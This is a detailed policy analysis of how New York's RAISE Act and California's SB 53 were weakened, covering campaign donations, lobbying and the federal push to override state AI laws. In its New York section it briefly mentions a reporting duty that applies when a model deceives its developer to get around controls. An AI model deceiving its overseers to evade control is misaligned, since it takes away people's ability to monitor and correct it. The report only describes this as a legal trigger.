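| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Cut by 90%; stricter than California for repeat violations |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | Not reported | 1 January 2027 | Delayed by nine months |

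The ban on release was the most ambitious part of the bill. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, compared the ban to a rule that might have stopped tobacco companies from selling cigarettes after their own research linked smoking to cancer. Without the ban, a company whose tests go badly must publish a summary of the results but may still release the model.

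The clearest loss of transparency is in the law's list of reportable incidents. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the June bill would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the theft counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The San Francisco Public Press (2026), a nonprofit news outlet, found that this change was made with 12 lines copied from California's law. A spokesman for Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, told the outlet that they had written the original clause to close that loophole.

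Lapowsky's description of the new definition as requiring reports only after harm has occurred is nearly right, but the final law has an exception. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Between 9 and 19 December, the legislators won back the 72-hour deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that they also won a requirement for detail in safety plans and a new state office with broader authority than California's. The office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can write further disclosure rules. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners, pay its costs and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

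Some of the text taken from California requires more disclosure than the June bill did. The June bill would have made companies keep their test records but not publish the results, while the final law makes them publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law also lowers the threshold for catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It gives smaller developers of frontier models some duties, including reporting incidents, although the clause on million-dollar penalties names only large developers. "Watered down" is a fair description of the law's safety duties, fines and list of incidents, but not of these additions.

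Some of the narrowing had happened before the June vote. An earlier version on the New York State Senate website required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Bores consulted companies including OpenAI and Anthropic while redrafting, and the TechCrunch article *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reported that the audit requirement was dropped as a result. Even Bores, the industry's main opponent in Albany, gave up an important provision in negotiation. Companies can evidently get a rule weakened by arguing for it, which makes it harder to assume that money explains the later changes.

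### Money raised for the governor

The best-documented fundraiser was held by the bill's supporters, who later lost most of the text they wanted. On 3 October 2025, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, Bores co-hosted it for her at a Manhattan restaurant, with AI experts and software engineers attending. It raised nearly $250,000 for her 2026 campaign, according to a New York Times report cited by the San Francisco Public Press.

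State records broadly support that figure. LittleSis (2026), a research group that tracks ties between business and politics, found at least $202,000 from 17 donors linked to AI in Hochul's filing for 12 July 2025 to 11 January 2026. It listed 14 people who work on AI safety or have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about dangerous AI. Together they gave $195,000, about four-fifths of the reported total. LittleSis focused on gifts of $5,000 or more, so smaller gifts may account for much of the rest.

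Three of the 14 work for Anthropic, which the law covers, but they probably wanted Hochul to keep the bill strong. Donations from the other large developers were smaller. LittleSis found $5,000 each from OpenAI's Chris Lehane and Ann O'Leary, $9,000 each from two Google employees, $7,500 from Microsoft's president and $5,000 from Meta, for a total of $40,500.

These figures leave out the money most relevant to the allegation against Hochul. In December The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, New York's technology trade group, had held fundraisers for her in recent weeks. Conway had opposed the bill for months. The San Francisco Public Press, again citing The New York Times, described a trip to San Francisco on which Conway and Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, helped Hochul raise donations. This may be one of the same events. Neither outlet gives an exact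 date or a sum.

The sum cannot be calculated from the records, because they list donors but usually not the event at which each one gave. New York Focus reported in *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule* (Bragg and Garber, 2026) that Hochul had declined to join the state's public financing programme, which would have required her to tell a regulator the date and hosts of each fundraiser and which gifts came from it. Her campaign said she declined to save taxpayers money. Her office has also refused requests for documents naming the hosts. An individual can give Hochul at most $18,000, so a host like Conway is valuable mainly for the other donors he brings, and outsiders can't connect those donors to him.

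The San Francisco Public Press also wrote that Leading the Future, the super PAC network, had donated to Hochul's campaign, but it gave no amount or date. LittleSis lists no gift from the network or from Conway, though it may have missed one, since it traced only about two-thirds of the money Hochul raised in the period. The article more likely counted Conway's fundraising as the network's. The article called Conway one of the network's principal backers, which is doubtful for the main super PAC, since nearly all of its money came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

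Hochul's spokeswoman, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges every bill on its merits. Any governor's office would say this, so the reply is weak evidence by itself. One fact in its favour is that Hochul crossed out the bill's text two months after its supporters gave her the largest sum that anyone has traced to a single event. But she had also raised money from the bill's opponents, in amounts nobody outside her campaign knows.

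Broadway producers gave Hochul a similar sum and had a more favourable outcome. She raised more than $243,000 from them and then proposed adding $150 million to a tax credit for theatre productions, as LittleSis noted.

### Lobbying, advertising and the threat from Washington

Opponents of the bill spent far more on persuasion than on donations that have been traced. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", meaning recruits, petitions and social media posts. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills. Google showed the group's advertisements on RAISE more than six million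 times, and some of its Facebook advertisements supplied a form letter to send to the governor. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like RAISE.

The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, ran a smaller campaign against the bill, spending between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements in the month before Hochul signed it. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated from Meta's advertising records that the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. The group's members include universities, so not all of the bill's opponents were large developers protecting their revenue.

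Leading the Future's attack on Bores may have worried Hochul more than any of this. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, in a primary he later lost. In the week of the redline, the network released its first advertisement against him, which attacked RAISE as part of "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Because the primary was more than six months away, Lapowsky suggested that the network was also targeting the governor. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that "the super PAC scared" Hochul. Bores told Fox News that "AI oligarchs" had already bought the White House and were now trying to buy statehouses.

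The advertisement probably came too late to shape a rewrite that appeared the same week. But Wired had reported in late November on the plan to defeat Bores, so Hochul had some notice of what the network would do to a politician it disliked. Gounardes said that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the amendments. If Hochul acted out of fear of the network, a search of her donation records would not reveal it, because the network's money would have influenced her without being donated to her.

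President Trump was also threatening state AI laws. In the week of the redline, he announced that he would sign an order against them, and he signed it about a week before Hochul signed RAISE. Hochul told reporters on 8 December, the day before the redline, that it would be "devastating" if Washington took away states' ability to protect their citizens. WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* reported that she acknowledged the order was now a factor in her decision. Some people had already suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, so a New York law with the same wording might have seemed less likely to draw a federal challenge.

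Hochul also faced pressure to keep the bill. Parents whose children had been harmed online urged her to sign it with minimal changes, a poll found that 84% of New Yorkers supported it, and 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators were in favour. Despite this support and the Bores fundraiser, the governor's first offer would not have kept the bill intact.

### Did the rewrite give donors what they wanted?

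Hochul raised money from both sides before she proposed her rewrite, so the timing alone does not show which side it favoured. Comparing the texts shows that it favoured the tech industry. A Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the group wanted RAISE to look more like California's law, and Hochul's proposal was California's law with few changes. The American Prospect relied mainly on this match to argue that the governor had sided with the companies whose allies were raising money for her.

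The match is real, but two things weaken the case. First, Hochul went further than Tech:NYC had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that in talks with lawmakers the group had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, but the rewrite dropped that wording. A governor trying to please this fundraiser could easily have kept it. Second, other industry groups got less than they wanted. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had asked Hochul to veto the bill, but she signed a modified version. Newsday reported that Leading the Future opposed the original bill but went along with the modified one.

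The other weakness in the evidence is that Hochul's staff copied from a public document. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the industry-friendly provisions moved into the New York amendment match California's text by about 95%. That figure covers only provisions carried over from California, so it was almost certain to be high, and it doesn't measure how much of the whole law is the same. It also doesn't show who suggested the copying, since any lawyer in the governor's office could have downloaded SB 53. A match would be much stronger evidence of influence if the amendment contained an unusual clause previously found only in a donor's private memo.

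Even a perfect match with a private memo would not show why Hochul chose California's wording. Samuels helped raise money for her and also argued publicly for that wording. She would have proposed SB 53 whether the argument persuaded her or she wanted to reward the fundraising. The money may also have given Samuels or Conway more time with her to make the argument. Separating these possibilities would require cases in which people either made the same argument or raised money, but not both. AI companies and startups were also urging Hochul to follow California, according to Axios, and the federal threat gave her a further reason to do so.

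Between 9 and 19 December, legislators recovered the 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. Hochul needed the sponsors' agreement for any amendment, and her only alternatives were to veto the bill or sign the original version. That is a simpler explanation for the restored provisions than the money Bores had raised in October. People who find it convincing should be equally willing to consider explanations that don't involve money for the deleted provisions.

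The American Prospect's sources also accused Hochul of letting the bill sit on her desk for months so that she could raise as much as possible from both sides. She held fundraisers with both while the bill was pending. But New York governors often leave contested bills until December, and in October Transformer's sources already expected her to sign by early January. A fair test of the accusation would compare how long she took over this bill with how long she took over bills that interested no large donors.

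### The case for copying California

Hochul gave her own reason in her signing memo, objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Lobbyists had made the same complaint about the release ban, but so had people with no stake in the industry. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", a problem he considered common to many laws. Before each release, a company would have had to guess what risk a court might later call unreasonable.

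Samuels argued that because every major technology company operates in both New York and California, identical laws would create "a de facto national standard" while Congress failed to act. Companies could prepare one set of documents, and opponents of state regulation could no longer complain of a patchwork of state laws. Hochul's office similarly called the state's approach a model for the nation.

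Critics replied that a law identical to SB 53 would add very little. Large developers already have to obey SB 53, so copying it would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the rewrite and vetoing the bill. Another complained that a law meant to set a minimum standard would become the maximum. A second enforcer would have some value, particularly if California ever stopped enforcing its own law, but this is much less than the legislature had voted for.

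Uniformity is a good reason to use the same definitions, the same revenue threshold and perhaps the same list of incidents, but it does not explain the lower fines. A company has the same paperwork whether the maximum fine for a first violation is $10 million or $1 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, the change cut that maximum from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. Hochul's staff may have copied California's figure along with everything else. But Hochul's published reasons don't account for the cut, which helped the companies more than any other change and contributed the least to a national standard.

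## California: one bill vetoed, one signed

Hochul's staff copied the text from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill also by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. Mostly the same companies followed both bills.

Newsom's party, his view of the technology industry and his friendships with its investors hardly changed in the year between the two decisions. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news outlet, noted that he also counts on the industry's gains to balance the state budget and might want its donors for a presidential campaign in 2028. All of this was true both times, so none of it can explain by itself why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The main changes that could explain the difference are the donations, the content of the bills and an expert report that Newsom commissioned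 after the veto.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, summarises SB 1047's main duties. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write safety protocols, guard against cyberattacks and make sure it could shut the model down. It would then have had to test the model for critical harms, hire an outside auditor and publish redacted records. The state attorney general could have demanded the full versions. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model harmed people or property, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

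According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to the bill. OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recounts that Anthropic first opposed the bill and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that "we are not certain of this". By then Wiener had softened the bill. He had dropped a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed explicit mention of shutting down or deleting a model as a remedy in court, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by the bill's supporters.

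Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

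### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not ban the release of models or set a safety standard. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, but most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The San Francisco Public Press counted five such developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

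Each of these companies must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does, whether it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years, but the state has no power to read the blacked-out parts.

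Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports stay confidential, and from 2027 the office must send the legislature an anonymised summary each year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour in response to a report.

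The law also bars companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so critics in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overstated the problem when they argued that employees would need to prove a coming disaster to qualify. The larger gap is that the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents.

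### What legislators cut, and who asked

In July 2025 an Assembly committee strengthened the bill by adding outside audits over the industry's objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. Amendments on 29 August and 5 September then weakened it, removing the audits and much else.

| Subject | Before the late amendments | Law as signed |
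|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Dollar threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Report if it could create a safety risk | Report only if it results in death or injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, officers and board members | Employees in safety roles |
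| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Power to change which developers are covered | Attorney general | Legislature, advised by the technology department |
| Size of a catastrophe | 100 deaths or injuries | More than 50 |

All but the last of these changes favoured the companies. The Assembly committee's analysis says the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it does not link each cut to a particular company. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave "technical assistance", and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over whistleblowers because the companies feared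 for their trade secrets and reputations. Gandhi defended the result as a balance.

Nobody has admitted to writing the edits. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The San Francisco Public Press requested records of his contacts with the industry, but officials withheld them under an exemption for legislators' correspondence.

The companies' lobbyists won only some of the changes they sought. After the 5 September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA jointly asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty, an end to the duty to explain redactions, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. The legislature passed SB 53 without these changes. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. SB 53 partly does this by letting the state accept federal rules that are at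 least as strict.

### Gifts to Newsom, his causes and legislators

In California, a **behested payment** is a gift to a charity or public body made at an elected official's request. The official must report such payments within 30 days once they reach $5,000 from one source in a year. The money doesn't go to the official, but it can earn the donor goodwill. *Stipulation, Decision, and Order* (2026), a settlement between Newsom and the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, describes such payments as a way for donors to seek favour.

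The table lists the traceable gifts. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports the 2025 gifts from Meta and Google, the settlement shows those from Apple and Amazon, and the Associated Press' *Tech companies spend millions on California political gifts* reports Facebook's. Ballotpedia and Gizmodo reported the gifts for Proposition 50, Newsom's 2025 ballot measure to redraw the state's congressional districts in the Democrats' favour.

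| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Donor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Facebook, now Meta | Pandemic relief and other causes, at Newsom's request | Nearly $27 million | Neither bill existed |
| 6 February 2025 | Apple | Wildfire relief, at Newsom's request | $250,000 | None registered on SB 53 |
| 14 March 2025 | Amazon | Wildfire relief, at Newsom's request | $200,000 | None registered on SB 53 |
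| June 2025 | Google | A cause, at Wiener's request | $10,000 | Against SB 1047; no public position on SB 53 |
| During 2025 | Meta | Causes, at the request of Newsom and legislators | $1,245,000 in 34 payments | Against AI regulation generally |
| August 2025 | Meta | California Democratic Party | $150,000 | As above |
| August 2025 | Meta | 20 sitting legislators from both parties | Up to $5,900 each | As above |
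| By 4 September 2025 | Michael Moritz, venture capitalist | Proposition 50 campaign | $2.5 million | None registered on SB 53 |
| 2025 | Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator | Proposition 50 campaign | $500,000 | None registered on SB 53 |

The table offers little evidence for a claim about Newsom. It contains no gift to his own campaigns from any of the five developers that SB 53 covers. CalMatters gives only a combined total for Meta's 34 payments, so Newsom's share is unclear. His spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said that such gifts "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". The Proposition 50 donors gave to a cause unrelated to AI, in a campaign that raised more than $120 million in 11 weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Trounces GOP With $120 Million Haul for Redistricting* (2025). But the campaign was Newsom's most important project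 that autumn, so he would have had reason to be grateful to its donors.

There is even less evidence for the months before the veto. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* relied mainly on Newsom's relationships: he was close to the investor Ron Conway, and Andreessen Horowitz had hired his confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulation and a separate bill to fund journalism, but it spent that money on persuasion. Without a dated gift, nobody can test whether a gift led to the veto. The claim is therefore unproved, but this does not clear Newsom, because he might have been thinking of future donations that no filing could show.

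Late reporting makes the gap harder to interpret. Newsom agreed to a $31,500 penalty for filing 36 reports late. The reports disclosed $5.5 million in payments, none of them from the five covered developers. He filed 34 of the reports on 5 September 2025, which was, almost certainly by coincidence, the day SB 53 was last amended.

Google's $10,000 gift is also hard to interpret as a payment for weaker rules. Wiener's bill gained its audit requirement the month after the gift and lost it in September, so the timing could suggest either that the gift strengthened the bill or that it weakened it, depending on which change one considers. The gift was also very small compared with the $3.5 million that Google spent on state lobbying that year.

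Meta's gifts to legislators fit the claim best, because they arrived in the month when the Assembly Appropriations Committee first weakened the bill. The final votes cannot show whether the gifts mattered. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7 and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 8. Only 15 legislators voted no, so at least five of Meta's 20 recipients did not vote against the bill, but a donor content with the softened text would not have needed them to. The committee decides in secret what to do with such bills, so its members' positions on the cuts are not public. A first step would be to check how many of the 20 recipients sat on the committee.

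### Testing the explanations against both decisions

Newsom signed SB 53 even though the traceable gifts were larger in 2025 than in 2024 and technology investors were paying for his ballot measure in the weeks before he signed. This is hard to square with the claim that donations simply made him hostile to AI rules. Money may instead have had its effect earlier, by softening the bill until donors could accept it. That would fit both the veto and the signing, but the evidence would be in drafting records that the legislature withheld. Anyone arguing this would also have to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after it was softened in August 2024.

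The content of the bills explains the two decisions well. The important difference was probably that SB 1047 regulated how companies behaved, while SB 53 mostly required them to disclose what they were doing. Companies have little reason to pay to stop a law that formalises what they already do, and Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many rivals already followed. Newsom stressed in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but that doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, which has the same limit and a revenue test that narrows it further.

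Two more of Newsom's decisions, in October 2025, support this explanation. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* describes rival bills on chatbots that act as companions. Newsom vetoed the one that would have kept many of these chatbots from children, objecting to its "broad restrictions", and favoured the milder one. His donors and advisers can hardly have changed between the two decisions, so the obvious difference is the content of the bills. But the industry also found the milder bill easier to accept, just as SB 53 drew nine registered opponents, including those who only wanted amendments, while SB 1047 drew 165. A governor who dislikes strict rules would therefore have made the same choices as one who wants to please technology donors. Distinguishing these motives would require a decision on a disclosure bill that the industry strongly opposed, or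 on a strict bill that it accepted.

The **expert report** came nine months after the veto, so it cannot explain that decision, but it may help explain why Newsom signed SB 53. He had asked for evidence and appointed a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group recommended public disclosure of safety information, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. It also favoured outside evaluation and protection for contractors, and warned against thresholds based on a company's size. The September amendments went against its advice on these last three points. The report therefore explains much of what SB 53 contains but very little of what legislators cut. Newsom may also have commissioned the report because he had already decided to sign something milder.

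Newsom's signing of SB 53 counts against the idea that he would reject any AI safety law his donors disliked. But the text of the bill, the strength of the opposition, the expert advice and the party in control of Washington had all changed since he vetoed SB 1047, and two decisions are too few to separate the effects of four changes. The decisions also weren't independent, since Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto and the governor's office joined the talks before the bill reached Newsom's desk. Both outcomes count as weakening, because Newsom blocked SB 1047 and SB 53 became law in a narrower form than its July draft. The comparison therefore lacks a transparency rule that officials left intact, which is the outcome that donations are supposed to make less likely.

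## The federal campaign to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure that would have blocked every state AI transparency rule. Large technology donors wanted those rules gone. Five months later, President Trump tried to achieve much of what the Senate had rejected by issuing an executive order.

Overriding state laws matters because the Commerce Department dropped its reporting rule before it took effect, leaving the states as the main source of binding disclosure duties for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) described a similar Illinois bill that adds independent audits. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that dislikes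 these duties can lobby each state separately or ask the federal government to remove them all at once.

Congress can override state laws by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject. A president cannot override them alone, but he can sue states, threaten their federal funding, and ask agencies or Congress to act.

### The moratorium and its successors in Congress

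On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Republicans had put the ban in that year's budget bill. The Senate's version of 5 June made it a condition of receiving federal broadband money, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. A later draft shortened the ban to five years. Either version would have applied to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which their governors had not yet signed.

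The plan collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina then voted to keep the ban, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

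The vote is good evidence that the industry's money was not enough to pass the ban, but the margin makes that evidence look stronger than it is. Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the provision, so Cruz must have voted to remove it even though he had championed it. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, so the count does not show how many senators would have backed a ban that could pass.

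The Senate vote is nearly useless for testing whether donations predict legislators' positions, because 99 senators voted the same way regardless of how much they had received in donations. A study would have to use members' earlier positions, such as committee votes and public statements, and compare members of the same party from similar places who had received different amounts.

Some of the money came after the defeat. Leading the Future started in August 2025, perhaps partly because its backers had just lost. In November, House Republicans considered adding an override to the annual defence bill. Democrats threatened to block the whole bill over it, and this attempt also failed.

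In March 2026, Blackburn published a 291-page draft that would override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Her apparent reversal can be explained without a donation. In 2025 she had objected to removing state laws with nothing in their place, and her draft would provide for a federal duty of care, published records of the data developers use, and lawsuits against developers.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a narrower proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, the proposal would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but not laws about how people sell or use AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at developers, so transparency rules would be among the laws most at risk. Whether the public would lose information depends on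 the federal duties that replaced them.

Members of both parties criticised the draft. Anthropic argued that any override should be "construed narrowly", according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026). By late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the argument over a federal override was still going on in December.

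### The order of 11 December 2025

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gave three reasons for acting against state laws. He said that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into models. He also said that some laws reach beyond state borders and so interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. The race with foreign adversaries underlay all three reasons. House members who supported him also cited that race in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, and warned of losing AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party.

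These reasons fit some state laws much better than others. Trump singled out only one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (unequal treatment of protected groups by automated systems). The start-up argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their main duties apply only to large developers. The bias argument hardly applies to either law. The RAISE Act, for example, is about catastrophic risks, which have little to do with a model's politics. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, nevertheless gave it as an example of the "woke" laws that the administration cited in defence of its policy.

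Two of Trump's instructions concern transparency. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel AI developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution. The likely objection to such laws is that requiring a developer to publish a safety framework arguably compels speech, which the First Amendment limits the government's power to do. He also told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

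The FCC could set a national standard without weakening transparency rules by copying SB 53 and applying it everywhere, which would give developers one set of documents to prepare. But in the same month, the administration recorded the withdrawal of the Commerce Department's reporting rule, which it could have finished instead. The main purpose of the FCC proceeding seems more likely to have been to displace state laws than to obtain more information from developers.

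The order also contains exemptions for child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI, but they are narrower than some coverage suggested. They limit only the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft for Congress, not lawsuits or funding cuts.

Critics replied that overriding state laws without a federal substitute would leave nobody regulating AI. Congress could pass a federal law later, but it had already failed twice to agree on one. The NYU Stern Center argued that companies wanted freedom from even minor rules while possibly looking to taxpayers to rescue them if their spending failed. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress that states needed their laws to deal with scams, deepfakes and harm to children.

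### What the agencies did

Most agencies missed their deadlines. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that three tasks due in March were unfinished or unannounced, and WLF found the same on 22 June. The table shows the position on 22 June, plus later steps by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

| Responsible | Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
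| Justice | Form a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Formed on 9 January |
| Commerce | List onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished by 22 June |
| Commerce | Bar listed states from leftover broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished by 22 June |
| FTC | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter models' truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |
| FCC | Open the proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting for the list on 22 June |
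| White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress | No date | Four pages, on 20 March |

The Next Web wrote in April that Commerce had published its list on time and had flagged laws in Colorado, California and New York. Axios and WLF, which were checking specifically for missed deadlines, contradict this.

Work on the disclosure standard had barely begun. The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr promised to open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But the deadline runs from the date Commerce publishes its list, so each month Commerce delayed pushed the deadline back.

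The FCC may also lack the power to override state AI laws. It had already asked in September 2025 whether it could, and *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced a joint objection from more than 20 attorneys general. They argued that none of the state laws at issue was "remotely related" to limiting who may enter or operate telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. An FCC standard would face the same objection in court.

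**The threat to states' broadband funding** can work even if nobody carries it out, because a legislator weighing a new AI bill has to consider the possible loss. The programme has $42.45 billion, and about $21 billion of it was left after states had planned their networks, according to S&P Global. Commerce then postponed its guidance on how states could spend the remainder, StateScoop reported.

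**The FTC's proposal** would treat a company as deceptive if it steered a model's answers away from what users reasonably expect, even when a state law required it, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that obeying a consumer protection law is not deception and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the FTC's concern as undisclosed objectives. On that reasoning, more disclosure would help a company defend itself, so the proposal poses little threat to transparency rules.

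The lawsuits had mixed results. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. In May, Colorado's legislators replaced the law with a narrower one that makes companies tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. The state's Democratic governor had also pressed for the change, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for it.

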